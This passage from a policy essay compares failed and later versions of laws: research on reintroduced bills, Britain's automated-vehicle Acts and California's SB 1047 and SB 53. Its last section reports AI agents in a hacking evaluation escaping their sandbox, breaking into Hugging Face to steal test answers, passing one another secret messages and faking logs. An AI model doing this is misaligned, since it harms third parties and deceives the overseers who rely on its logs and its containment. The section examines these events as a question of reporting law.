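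The Italian results apply only partly to bills that fail and return. In the model, a short horizon does harm by encouraging politicians to pass something while they can. The British wash-up has a similar rush, but party managers decide what gets through. If an election stops a weak bill from passing, the lapse may even help. Gratton and colleagues make a similar point about gridlock, which they list as one way to reduce the overproduction of laws.

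The mechanism should also be weaker in countries where individual members rarely get their own bills passed. At Westminster, ministers introduce most of the bills that become law, and professional drafters write them. Ministers may still want credit for a law before anyone can judge it, and the main duties in technology laws often take effect some time after passage, which postpones that judgment.

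The indicators cover little more than clarity and leave out fit, workability and adaptability. Part of the change in Italy may also come from the kind of law that weak governments made. These governments combined unrelated subjects in one law and relied more on executive orders and delegated powers, and ordinary laws fell from 86% of the total to 46%.

An American study, *Signalling Incentives and the Quality of Legislation* (Giommoni, Morelli and Paserman, 2022), used different measures to test whether too many bills lower the quality of laws. In 1979, the House removed its limit of 25 cosponsors per bill. More members could then show support by signing a colleague's bill, and the number of House bills dropped sharply. The study compared the House with the Senate, which had never had a limit, using 117,456 bills and 5,670 laws from 1973 to 1989.

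After the change, later laws cited House laws more often, and House laws were more likely to enter the United States Code, the official collection of permanent federal law. The best laws improved most, while those near the bottom in quality barely changed. Giommoni and colleagues conclude that the House had already been filtering out the worst bills, and that the large number of bills had mainly left it less time to improve the good ones.

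This suggests that reintroduced bills could lower the quality of other laws by taking up legislators' time. The effect is probably small for bills that no committee examines. The study doesn't measure reintroduced bills separately. Citations are also a flawed measure of quality, because an act that amends an earlier law has to cite it, so a badly drafted law that has to be amended often could score well.

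### Whether the text got better

None of these studies measures whether a bill's text improved between one attempt and the next. González-Aller measures whether returning bills pass, and the 2025 preprint measures which failed bills return. Gelman and Wilkerson's team trace where provisions came from. The Italian and American studies measure quality, but they compare whole periods of lawmaking rather than successive versions of the same bill.

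Text-reuse analysis could fill part of the gap. Researchers who have matched a failed bill with its successor can list the passages that differ, just as they can trace the AI definitions that legislatures copy from one another. Someone who knows the subject would then have to judge each change for clarity, fit, workability and adaptability. The list alone would show how many sponsors changed anything of substance. Burstein and colleagues, whom González-Aller quotes, thought that members "rarely propose alternative ways of expressing the same policy ideas", but they relied on bill summaries, which can stay the same while important details change.

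Some bills do change a great deal when they are reintroduced. González-Aller followed the Health Equity and Accountability Act, a bill to reduce racial and ethnic gaps in health care. Members of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses took turns introducing it in the House, eight times between 2003 and 2018. By 2011 it had grown to 637 pages, and more than 350 outside groups helped update the 2014 version to reflect new research and the Affordable Care Act. Its supporters didn't expect it to pass, but they wanted up-to-date text that allies had already approved and that could be added to a larger bill. That preparation had helped them get several health equity provisions into the Affordable Care Act in 2009–10.

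The bill would appear as eight failures in a table of pass rates. Under González-Aller's method, none of the six versions from the period she studied would count as a repeat, because each had a different sponsor.

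## Did losing a bill and starting again improve Britain's self-driving vehicle law?

Britain has drafted its law on self-driving vehicles three times. The first version was in a February 2017 bill that lapsed when the government called an early election. The second became law in 2018 and kept most of the first. The third, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, followed a four-year expert review and replaced much of the second. MPs had questioned the first version line by line before it lapsed, so readers can check which of their objections later drafters addressed, and when.

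### Three texts in seven years

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | The government announces a Modern Transport Bill on driverless cars, drones and spaceports, but never introduces a bill of that name |
| February 2017 | Ministers introduce the Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill |
| May 2017 | The bill lapses when Parliament dissolves |
| October 2017 | Ministers introduce the Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill |
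| March 2018 | The government asks the Law Commissions to review the law |
| July 2018 | The Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill becomes law |
| January 2022 | The Law Commissions publish their final report |
| May 2022 | The government promises a Transport Bill that would cover self-driving vehicles, but never introduces it |
| November 2023 | Ministers introduce the Automated Vehicles Bill |
| 20 May 2024 | The Automated Vehicles Bill becomes law |

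The Law Commissions are independent public bodies, one for England and Wales and one for Scotland, that review areas of law and recommend reforms. The 2024 Act, which is based on their work, was nearly lost to an election, as the 2017 bill had been. It became law two days before the prime minister called the election.

Besides insurance for automated vehicles, the 2017 bill covered charging points for electric ones, vehicle testing, civil aviation, fees for driver-awareness courses and a new offence of shining a laser at a vehicle. Carrying the bill over to the next session would have kept these measures together, but the election let ministers separate them. A measure protecting the customers of failed travel companies passed on its own in November 2017, and the laser offence followed in May 2018. New rules on licensing air traffic control did not pass until 2021. The 2018 Act kept only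 automated vehicles and electric charging.

### What counts as monitoring?

Clause 1 of the 2017 bill required the transport secretary to keep a list of automated vehicles, and the bill's insurance rules applied only to listed vehicles. A vehicle qualified if the minister believed it could safely drive itself in at least some circumstances "without having to be monitored by an individual".

The MPs examining the bill spent their whole morning sitting on 16 March 2017 on this clause. The House of Commons' *Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill (Third sitting)* (2017) records that Richard Fuller, a Conservative, wanted to replace "monitored" with "controlled" because a person can monitor a car without controlling it. He argued that people would buy these cars to free up their time, and would lose that benefit if they still had to watch the road. He also feared that after a crash they would get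 the blame for not watching closely enough.

The clause described vehicles that did not need monitoring. Steve Baker, another Conservative, saw that if it instead described vehicles that did not need controlling, the list could include cars that someone still had to watch, which Fuller wanted to avoid.

Baker was right about the logic, but Fuller had found a gap, because the bill didn't define how much attention counts as monitoring. The minister, John Hayes, compared automated driving to an airliner's autopilot. The comparison didn't help much, since pilots monitor an autopilot and remain responsible for the plane. Labour's Richard Burden noted that automatic emergency braking also works without anyone monitoring it, so a literal reading might put ordinary cars on the list. Hayes said he would look into the wording and write to the committee. The bill fell before MPs could return to the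 clause.

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* no longer mentions monitoring in the test for the list, which requires only that vehicles be capable of "safely driving themselves". Monitoring still appears in the Act's interpretation section, quoted in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, under which a vehicle is driving itself when it is "not being controlled, and does not need to be monitored". The drafters used both words that MPs had argued over but explained neither.

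The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes much closer to an answer. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, and not a person, controls its motion, and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The Act thus specifies what a person would be watching and for what purpose. This definition covers someone whose foot hovers over the brake but not a passenger who looks out of the window.

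Applying the wordings to particular vehicles shows how they differ. The middle column of the table is Fuller's suggestion. The table does not cover whether each vehicle is safe enough.

| Vehicle | "Monitored" (2017 bill) | "Controlled" (Fuller) | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that steers and brakes itself on a motorway while the driver must watch the road | Out | In | Out |
| Car that drives itself on a motorway and gives the driver ten seconds' warning before handing back control | Unclear | In | In |
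| Driverless taxi whose control-room staff respond when it reports a problem | Unclear | In | In |
| Driverless taxi whose control-room staff watch its cameras, ready to brake | Out | In | Out |

The two unclear cases are the ones that matter commercially. A driver who has to respond to a warning must stay awake and in the seat, which someone could call a light form of monitoring. The taxi's control room also has to watch for trouble, and the 2024 Act makes the licensed operators of such vehicles responsible for detecting problems during a journey. Without the words about immediate intervention, doing this duty well might have taken an operator's vehicles outside the definition.

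The 2024 Act also changes what insurers have to establish after a crash. Under the 2018 Act, they must establish whether the vehicle was in a mode that did not need monitoring. Under the new rules, a vehicle is driving itself if an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, and each authorisation must state how a driver switches the feature on and off. The vehicle's data should usually show whether the feature was engaged.

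### Other objections from 2017

Several more of the objections raised in March 2017 reappear, in one form or another, as provisions of the later Acts.

| Question in the 2017 committee | 2018 Act | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Should ministers consult on and publish their criteria? (Andy McDonald, Labour) | No duty to do so | Statement of safety principles, after consultation and a vote in both Houses |
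| Should the list separate partly from fully automated vehicles? (Rob Marris, Labour; Iain Stewart, Conservative) | Single list | Each feature authorised for use either with or without a person ready to take control |
| When is it wrong to let a vehicle drive itself? (McDonald) | Not defined | Each authorisation specifies locations and circumstances |
| Can ministers remove a vehicle that turns out to be dangerous? (Greg Knight, Conservative) | Minister keeps the list up to date | Powers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, with appeals |
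| Does "operating system" cover all the software that matters? (Baker) | Replaced by "software" | No further change |
| Does the insurance policy attach to the vehicle or to a person? (Marris) | Same wording as in 2017 | Reworded |

Baker's point was the only one the 2018 Act dealt with fully. The 2017 bill let insurers limit payouts if the owner had tampered with the car's operating system or failed to update it. Hansard's *Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2017) records Baker's explanation that an operating system only manages a computer's hardware. The driving program is an application running on top of it, so a court might have found that the clause missed the most important software. Hayes turned down the amendment that day but agreed to consider it. The 2018 Act refers simply to software, and it penalises owners for missed updates only if those updates are safety-critical.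 Kit Malthouse, a Conservative, had drawn that distinction in the same debate, objecting that an update might only make a car take bends more comfortably.

A problem raised by Marris, a former personal injury lawyer, has taken longer to fix. Clause 2 required the insurer to pay if "the vehicle is insured" and "an insured person", or anyone else, was hurt. Marris asked who the insured person was if the policy covered the vehicle. A child travelling alone in a fully automated car, for example, could not hold a policy. Hayes replied that drivers would take out insurance as they do now and that another clause made this clear. The 2018 Act kept the mismatch. The 2024 Act corrects it by requiring that "an insured person" was using the vehicle at the time, but the government has not yet brought the correction into force, so the old wording is still the law more than nine years after Marris raised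 the problem.

A match between an MP's objection and a later clause doesn't prove that the objection led to the clause. The Law Commissions consulted widely and would probably have noticed most of these problems anyway. The table shows that the second attempt left most of the known problems in place, although ministers had the record of the first debate.

### The criteria that the opposition wanted

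McDonald's amendment, the first the committee debated, would have required the transport secretary to consult on the criteria for calling a vehicle automated and to publish them. Any change to the criteria would have needed another consultation with manufacturers, insurers and others. In notes sent to him the night before, the government explained that Parliament would have no procedure for approving the list because it was an administrative matter.

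The Conservatives thought the amendment was unnecessary. Knight said any good minister would consult anyway. Hayes argued that the definition decided what went on the list and the minister only published the list, so there was no discretion to control. This argument was weak because the clause depended on the minister's opinion and contained a word the committee couldn't agree on. McDonald withdrew the amendment after Hayes promised to consult and to publish the relevant standards as they developed.

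Because the statute imposes no duty, readers have not always shared Hayes's view of the list. In *Automated vehicles*, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) of the law firm DAC Beachcroft say the 2018 Act leaves listing to the minister's discretion.

The 2024 Act went further than McDonald had asked. The transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely, and must consult organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety. The first statement takes effect only if both Houses approve it, and either House can block a revision within 40 days. Until a statement is in effect, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle. This last provision matters most because it gives the government a reason to finish the statement.

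Progress has still been slow. The Department for Transport called for evidence in 2025, and its *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles in June 2026, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The consultation closed on 9 September. The trade body ITS UK called the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

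The safety standard took years to choose. The Law Commissions consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions recommended that ministers set the standard. When the government proposed "competent and careful" in a later consultation, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not. The 2024 Act requires a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers introduced the bill without that phrase and added it by ordinary amendment in the House of Lords, so this important improvement did not depend on a bill failing.

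The draft principles don't quite answer McDonald's question of how officials would decide that a vehicle no longer needs a person to monitor it. The department considered a principle on this but left it out because it regarded the point as implicit in the others. The draft also sets no numerical safety standard. The department argued that Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically meaningful results, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. In workshops it commissioned, members of the public moderately supported "careful and competent" but often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

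### Starting with insurance

McDonald complained in 2017 that a bill had approached an exciting technology from "the wrong end of the telescope" by starting with insurance. Hayes admitted this was a strange place to begin, but said a lack of suitable insurance could stop investment.

Ordinary motor insurance covers harm caused by a driver, so if a car's software caused a crash, the victim might have to sue the manufacturer, which could take years. Under the bill's single-insurer model, the motor insurer pays the victim first, whether a person or the vehicle was driving, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The policy also covers the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself, since they are then more like a passenger.

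The 2018 Act took this model of insurer liability from the 2017 bill, and the 2024 Act keeps it. Most of the 2024 Act's changes to it add the word "authorised" before "automated", so that insurers are liable for vehicles ministers have authorised instead of vehicles on the list.

The insurance model survived three drafts, and the evidence suggests that this was not due to entrenchment. Insurers told the committee that the model worked for them, and Fuller replied that their approval might be necessary but was not sufficient. The Law Commissions, which had no stake in the original choice, later examined the insurance rules and judged them good enough for the time being.

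The law around the model did change. The 2018 Act's provisions on automated vehicles were almost entirely about insurance, while the 2024 Act deals with whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself and who answers for it. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally not guilty of offences arising from the way the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. Journeys with nobody ready to take control need a licensed operator. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to persuade people wrongly that it can drive itself. Marris had raised this worry in 2017, imagining a driver who made a cup of tea in a car he wrongly thought was self-driving.

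Drafters could not have reached this framing by rewording the 2017 bill. They needed a new statute, and the insurance rules became a supporting part of it.

### An empty list

The government brought the 2018 Act's list into force in April 2021, with lane-keeping systems that take over from the driver on motorways in mind. It drew up a *Sample* list with an invented manufacturer to show carmakers what an entry would look like. When the real list appeared in April 2022, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) listed no vehicles. There were still none on 19 June 2026, according to Allchorne and colleagues.

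The reason may lie partly outside the law. Mercedes-Benz began selling a car with such a lane-keeping system in Germany in 2022, and manufacturers decide which countries to sell in. But the list also had a design problem. Between 2017 and 2018 the drafters added a condition that a listed vehicle "may lawfully be used when driving itself", and the Act did little to settle when that was lawful or who would be prosecuted if the vehicle broke a traffic rule. Listing therefore depended on other law that largely did not yet exist. Lawyers also read the condition differently. Allchorne and colleagues write that a vehicle could operate legally only once listed, while the statute suggests that it must be legal first.

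The 2024 Act abolishes the list and replaces it with a public register of authorisations. But the sections that do this, along with the rest of the authorisation scheme, were not in force by June 2026, so the list remains and now has a new use. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, says that companies wanting to run pilots without a safety driver need a place on the list. They also need a special order exempting the vehicle from rules that assume a driver and, if they carry passengers, a permit under a scheme created by the 2024 Act.

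That passenger scheme began on 15 May 2026, well before the rest of the regime. In London the government grants the permit but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that no operator there had completed the first stage of an application by early September. When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, they used ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene. The 2024 Act accurately classifies these cars as not travelling autonomously, because someone is monitoring them with a view to immediate intervention.

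### How the versions compare

The law improved most in clarity. The 2018 Act did little more than rearrange the disputed words, whereas the 2024 Act defines monitoring and gives owners and insurers a register to check. Developers still can't be sure that a vehicle will be authorised, because it must drive to an "acceptably safe standard" and pose an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. The uncertainty is now about what counts as safe instead of what counts as self-driving, which is probably an improvement, since the regulator ought to be deciding what is safe.

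The first two versions were narrow by design. They dealt with compensation after a crash but did almost nothing to prevent one, and they have protected no victims so far because no listed vehicle has been on the road. The 2024 Act covers more of the problem and is better suited to vehicles that drive themselves only some of the time. It lets ministers authorise particular features for particular places and conditions, whereas the old list recorded only that a vehicle could drive itself somewhere.

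Workability is harder to judge. The insurance duty is simple and builds on a system that insurers already run, but they have never paid a claim under it. Companies and officials have far more to do under the 2024 scheme. In June 2026 the department still had to consult on the details of authorisation, and in the meantime a company that wants to run a driverless taxi needs several separate approvals. The 2017 bill might even be the more workable of the two, though only because it covered much less.

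The 2024 Act is more adaptable than its predecessors. Officials can change the conditions of one authorisation or suspend it when a fault appears, and ministers can revise the safety principles without a new statute. This flexibility leaves much of the law's content to rules that ministers have yet to write. Hayes said in 2017 that the government wanted to avoid dictating what the technology would become, and the 2024 Act serves that aim better than his own bill did.

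### Did the lapse or the review do the work?

Losing the first bill did little to improve the law. The second bill arrived less than six months later, and Hayes had already agreed to consider changing "operating system" to "software" at the first bill's next stage. An ordinary amendment could also have moved the word "monitored". The election did lead to the bundle being split up, which may have made each part easier to examine but did not improve the definition of a self-driving vehicle.

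The Law Commissions' review was the more important cause. It ran for almost four years and covered criminal law, passenger services and safety regulation as well as insurance. The election probably did not prompt the review. Before the bill fell, Hayes had told the committee that it was only a first step and that a wider regulatory framework would have to follow. The government commissioned the review while the second bill was still before Parliament, so it had planned from the outset to pass a small law and revisit the subject.

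The law also improved because the technology had advanced. When MPs argued over "monitored" in 2017, carmakers were selling little beyond driver assistance. By the time the Commissions reported, regulators at the United Nations had agreed on technical rules for motorway lane-keeping systems, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in the United States. Drafters in 2022 could test a definition against real vehicles. Some of the improvement would therefore have come with any later bill, but the 2018 Act suggests that a new bill alone was not enough.

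### What the delay cost

The bill's lapse did almost no harm to the law on self-driving vehicles. It delayed the insurance rules by about a year at most, and the government then waited until 2021 to bring the list into force. The laser offence, which was already needed, also came about a year later than it might have.

The longer wait for a full safety law could have done more harm. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. If the delay kept similar vehicles off British roads, it has led to deaths. But the London Assembly, the capital's elected scrutiny body, doubts that American results will carry over to London's more complex roads (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who's driving the future of autonomous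 transport in London?*, 2026). The committee also noted that no fully driverless passenger service had yet opened anywhere in Europe. Germany passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2021, so an earlier British Act might not have brought them to the streets much sooner.

By waiting, Britain also avoided writing a full set of safety rules too early. The United Nations is preparing a broader regulation on automated driving, which the department expects to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. Like Britain's law, it requires vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, so manufacturers should not face different tests in Britain and elsewhere. Anyone drafting a detailed British standard in 2017 would have had to guess what the UN would choose.

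The delay after January 2022 is harder to defend. The Law Commissions had finished their work, but ministers never introduced the bill they promised that May, and the Act became law 28 months after the report. More than two years later, the government still has not made the rules that would put the Act's main provisions into effect. In June 2025 ministers said they were aiming for the second half of 2027, more than ten years after the committee first asked what "monitored" meant.

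## What changed between California's vetoed SB 1047 and the law that followed it?

Britain's first vehicle bill ran out of time, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a successor bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 met only some of the objections in Newsom's veto message, and the clause that caused the most trouble in the law's first year came from negotiations in September 2025.

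### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to match them on common benchmarks. The version that passed in August dropped the benchmark comparison and covered models that both exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. A company could estimate both figures before training.

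SB 1047 would also have imposed duties before training began. Developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole model down, according to *SB 53* (2025), written by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on the successor bill. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths or crippled infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

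Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the scheme, and the Government Operations Agency could have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. The bill's final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control.

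### Repairs before the final vote

Two weeks before the final votes, Wiener amended the bill heavily. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes from a supporter's point of view. He was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups that sponsored the bill.

The best-known amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The old wording required a developer to give reasonable assurance that its model would not cause a disaster, which is hard to do when models behave in unexpected ways. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, requires a developer to do what a sensible developer would do in the same position. The amended bill listed factors for a court to consider, such as the quality of the company's safety protocol.

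Other amendments made the bill easier to comply with. Developers had to record their tests before release rather than specify them before training, because testing changes as a model develops. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model had no obligations. Small companies could therefore tell whether the bill applied to them, although no agency could change the threshold as costs fell.

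Some changes weakened the bill. Developers would face fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a company that wrote no protocol could avoid a fine if no such harm or risk followed. Wiener also dropped plans for a dedicated regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. In return, the amended bill would have required companies to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, and would have made the rules for auditors binding.

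Wiener made all of these changes in a single round while the bill was still pending. The clearer standard of care and the more realistic date for testing are among the best examples of improved drafting in the sequence, and the bill's failure did not cause either of them.

### The governor's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's design on several grounds. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone. He did not use the argument of eight members of Congress from California, who wrote to him that the dangers were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

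Newsom thought covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. Finally, he wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI was heading and could keep pace with it.

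These objections were difficult to satisfy together, because covering small models would have broadened the law while sparing basic uses would have narrowed it. A bill limited to high-risk uses would have been a different kind of law, closer to the list of uses in the EU's AI Act.

Newsom asked a group of academics to work out what a better law would contain. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group considered harms that had already occurred, but also drew on historical cases, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. One of its cases was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. From this, the group concluded that governments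 should require AI companies to disclose their own risk research early.

Its final report, in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish how they assess and reduce risks, and outsiders would evaluate the results. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The group suggested protecting whistleblowers even when a company had broken no law, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might be dangerous but legal.

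The group thought no single threshold was enough to define a law's scope. It warned against ordinary measures of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build influential and possibly risky models. It also wanted lawmakers to provide a way to change both the thresholds and what they measure.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

SB 53 began in early 2025 with two of the least contested parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37–0. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding duties based on the working group's report.

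A week later the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill further. The July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the amendments required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but would not need that ability.

On 5 September, about a week before the session ended, Wiener cut back SB 53. The committee's staff listed more than a dozen changes and said they were made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 before and after those cuts.

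| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 in mid-2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | All general models from a developer that has trained one with over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's annual revenue | No test | Over $100 million | Over $500 million for the main duties, no test for the basic ones |
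| Main duties | Protocol and shutdown ability before training, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety protocol, report on each model | Publish and follow a safety framework, shorter report on each model |
| Outside audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None, but developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same deadlines, fewer incidents |
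| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk | $10 million | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, who could also seek damages and court orders | Attorney general | Attorney general, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for serious safety risks |
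| Who can update the definitions | Government Operations Agency, by regulation | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature only, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in size and in when they apply. For a developer that spent $500 million on computing to train a model, a violation that caused harm could have cost $50 million under SB 1047, and a repeat $150 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties. But SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a company for failing to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident even if no one is harmed, which SB 1047 did not allow after its August 2024 amendments.

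A few of the September changes made SB 53 stronger. A risk now counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, down from 100 in the earlier draft. Developers below the revenue limit, which the July draft would have exempted entirely, must now publish basic information about their models and report incidents.

Removing the attorney general's rulemaking power went against the working group's advice on updating thresholds. The July draft let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, though only the legislature could extend the term to companies with fewer resources or well behind the frontier. Under the signed law, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year, but the legislature must pass a new bill to make them.

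### Better targeted, or mainly weaker?

Anthropic, the only major AI developer to support SB 53 openly, told the committee that the bill replaced the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" with disclosure. It argued that the companies were already publishing safety policies, and that a law would stop them from quietly dropping these when competition increased. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly described SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that several opponents of SB 1047, including the venture capitalist Martin Casado, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, also praised its successor as more balanced and technically realistic.

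The case for this reading is that nobody knows yet which safety measures work best. A statute that prescribes particular measures could make companies keep using poor ones, while published frameworks let outsiders compare different methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on these grounds as a critical first step that will produce evidence for later laws. Cuéllar, one of the report's contributors, had a stake in the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the report, has since joined OpenAI.

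Others think the changes mostly weakened the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), criticised late changes to who qualifies for protection. The amendments removed contractors, leaving outside testers and auditors unprotected, although they are among the people most likely to find a dangerous fault. The definition also excludes engineers at the company who don't work on safety.

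Another weakness is that each company writes its own standard. The law requires a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk, but sets no standard for how well it must manage that risk. A company that promises less will find its framework easier to follow and risk fewer fines.

The first reading is right that SB 53's duties are easier to carry out than those in SB 1047, but it is much less convincing about scope. Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 keeps the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out in September 2025, quoting the working group's warning about company size. A laboratory that spent billions on training before it sold anything would have only the basic duties. SB 53's duties also depend no more on how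 people use a model than SB 1047's did.

Dropping the cost test widened the law a little, because more developers will pass 10²⁶ operations as training gets cheaper. Even so, SB 53 follows only part of Newsom's veto message. It responds to his request for evidence and removes the strict standards he thought too broad, but it does less than SB 1047 to address the danger of small models and keep pace with the technology.

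### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework calls for on models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputes the claim. Before SB 53, breaking such a promise would mainly have hurt the company's reputation, so the law had made some difference. But the dispute still depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework, which the company may change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

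A more serious incident tested SB 53 that summer. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, in an environment without internet access. Agents built on the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

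*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why SB 53 might not require a developer to report a security incident. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, and the other, which covers a model that deceives its developer, applies only when several conditions are all met. Most of these limits date from September 2025.

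| Incident | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Reportable | Only if someone dies or suffers injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if someone dies or suffers injury |
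| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July wording would probably have covered the attack. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control and imposed costs on another company, which arguably counts as damage to property. There was also evidence of deception. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so it was not designed to provoke deception. Under the signed law, the main remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet,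 because the attack injured no one and did limited financial damage.

Their broader criticism is that the definition requires officials to know things they could learn only from a report. Until someone investigates, it is usually unclear whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to give only the date, a short description, its reasons for reporting and whether the incident involved internal use.

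Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill counted a model acting in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of controls, as incidents. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about how serious the attack was. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 would have given an auditor access every year. METR and Redwood Research had access only because OpenAI invited them. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of events, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

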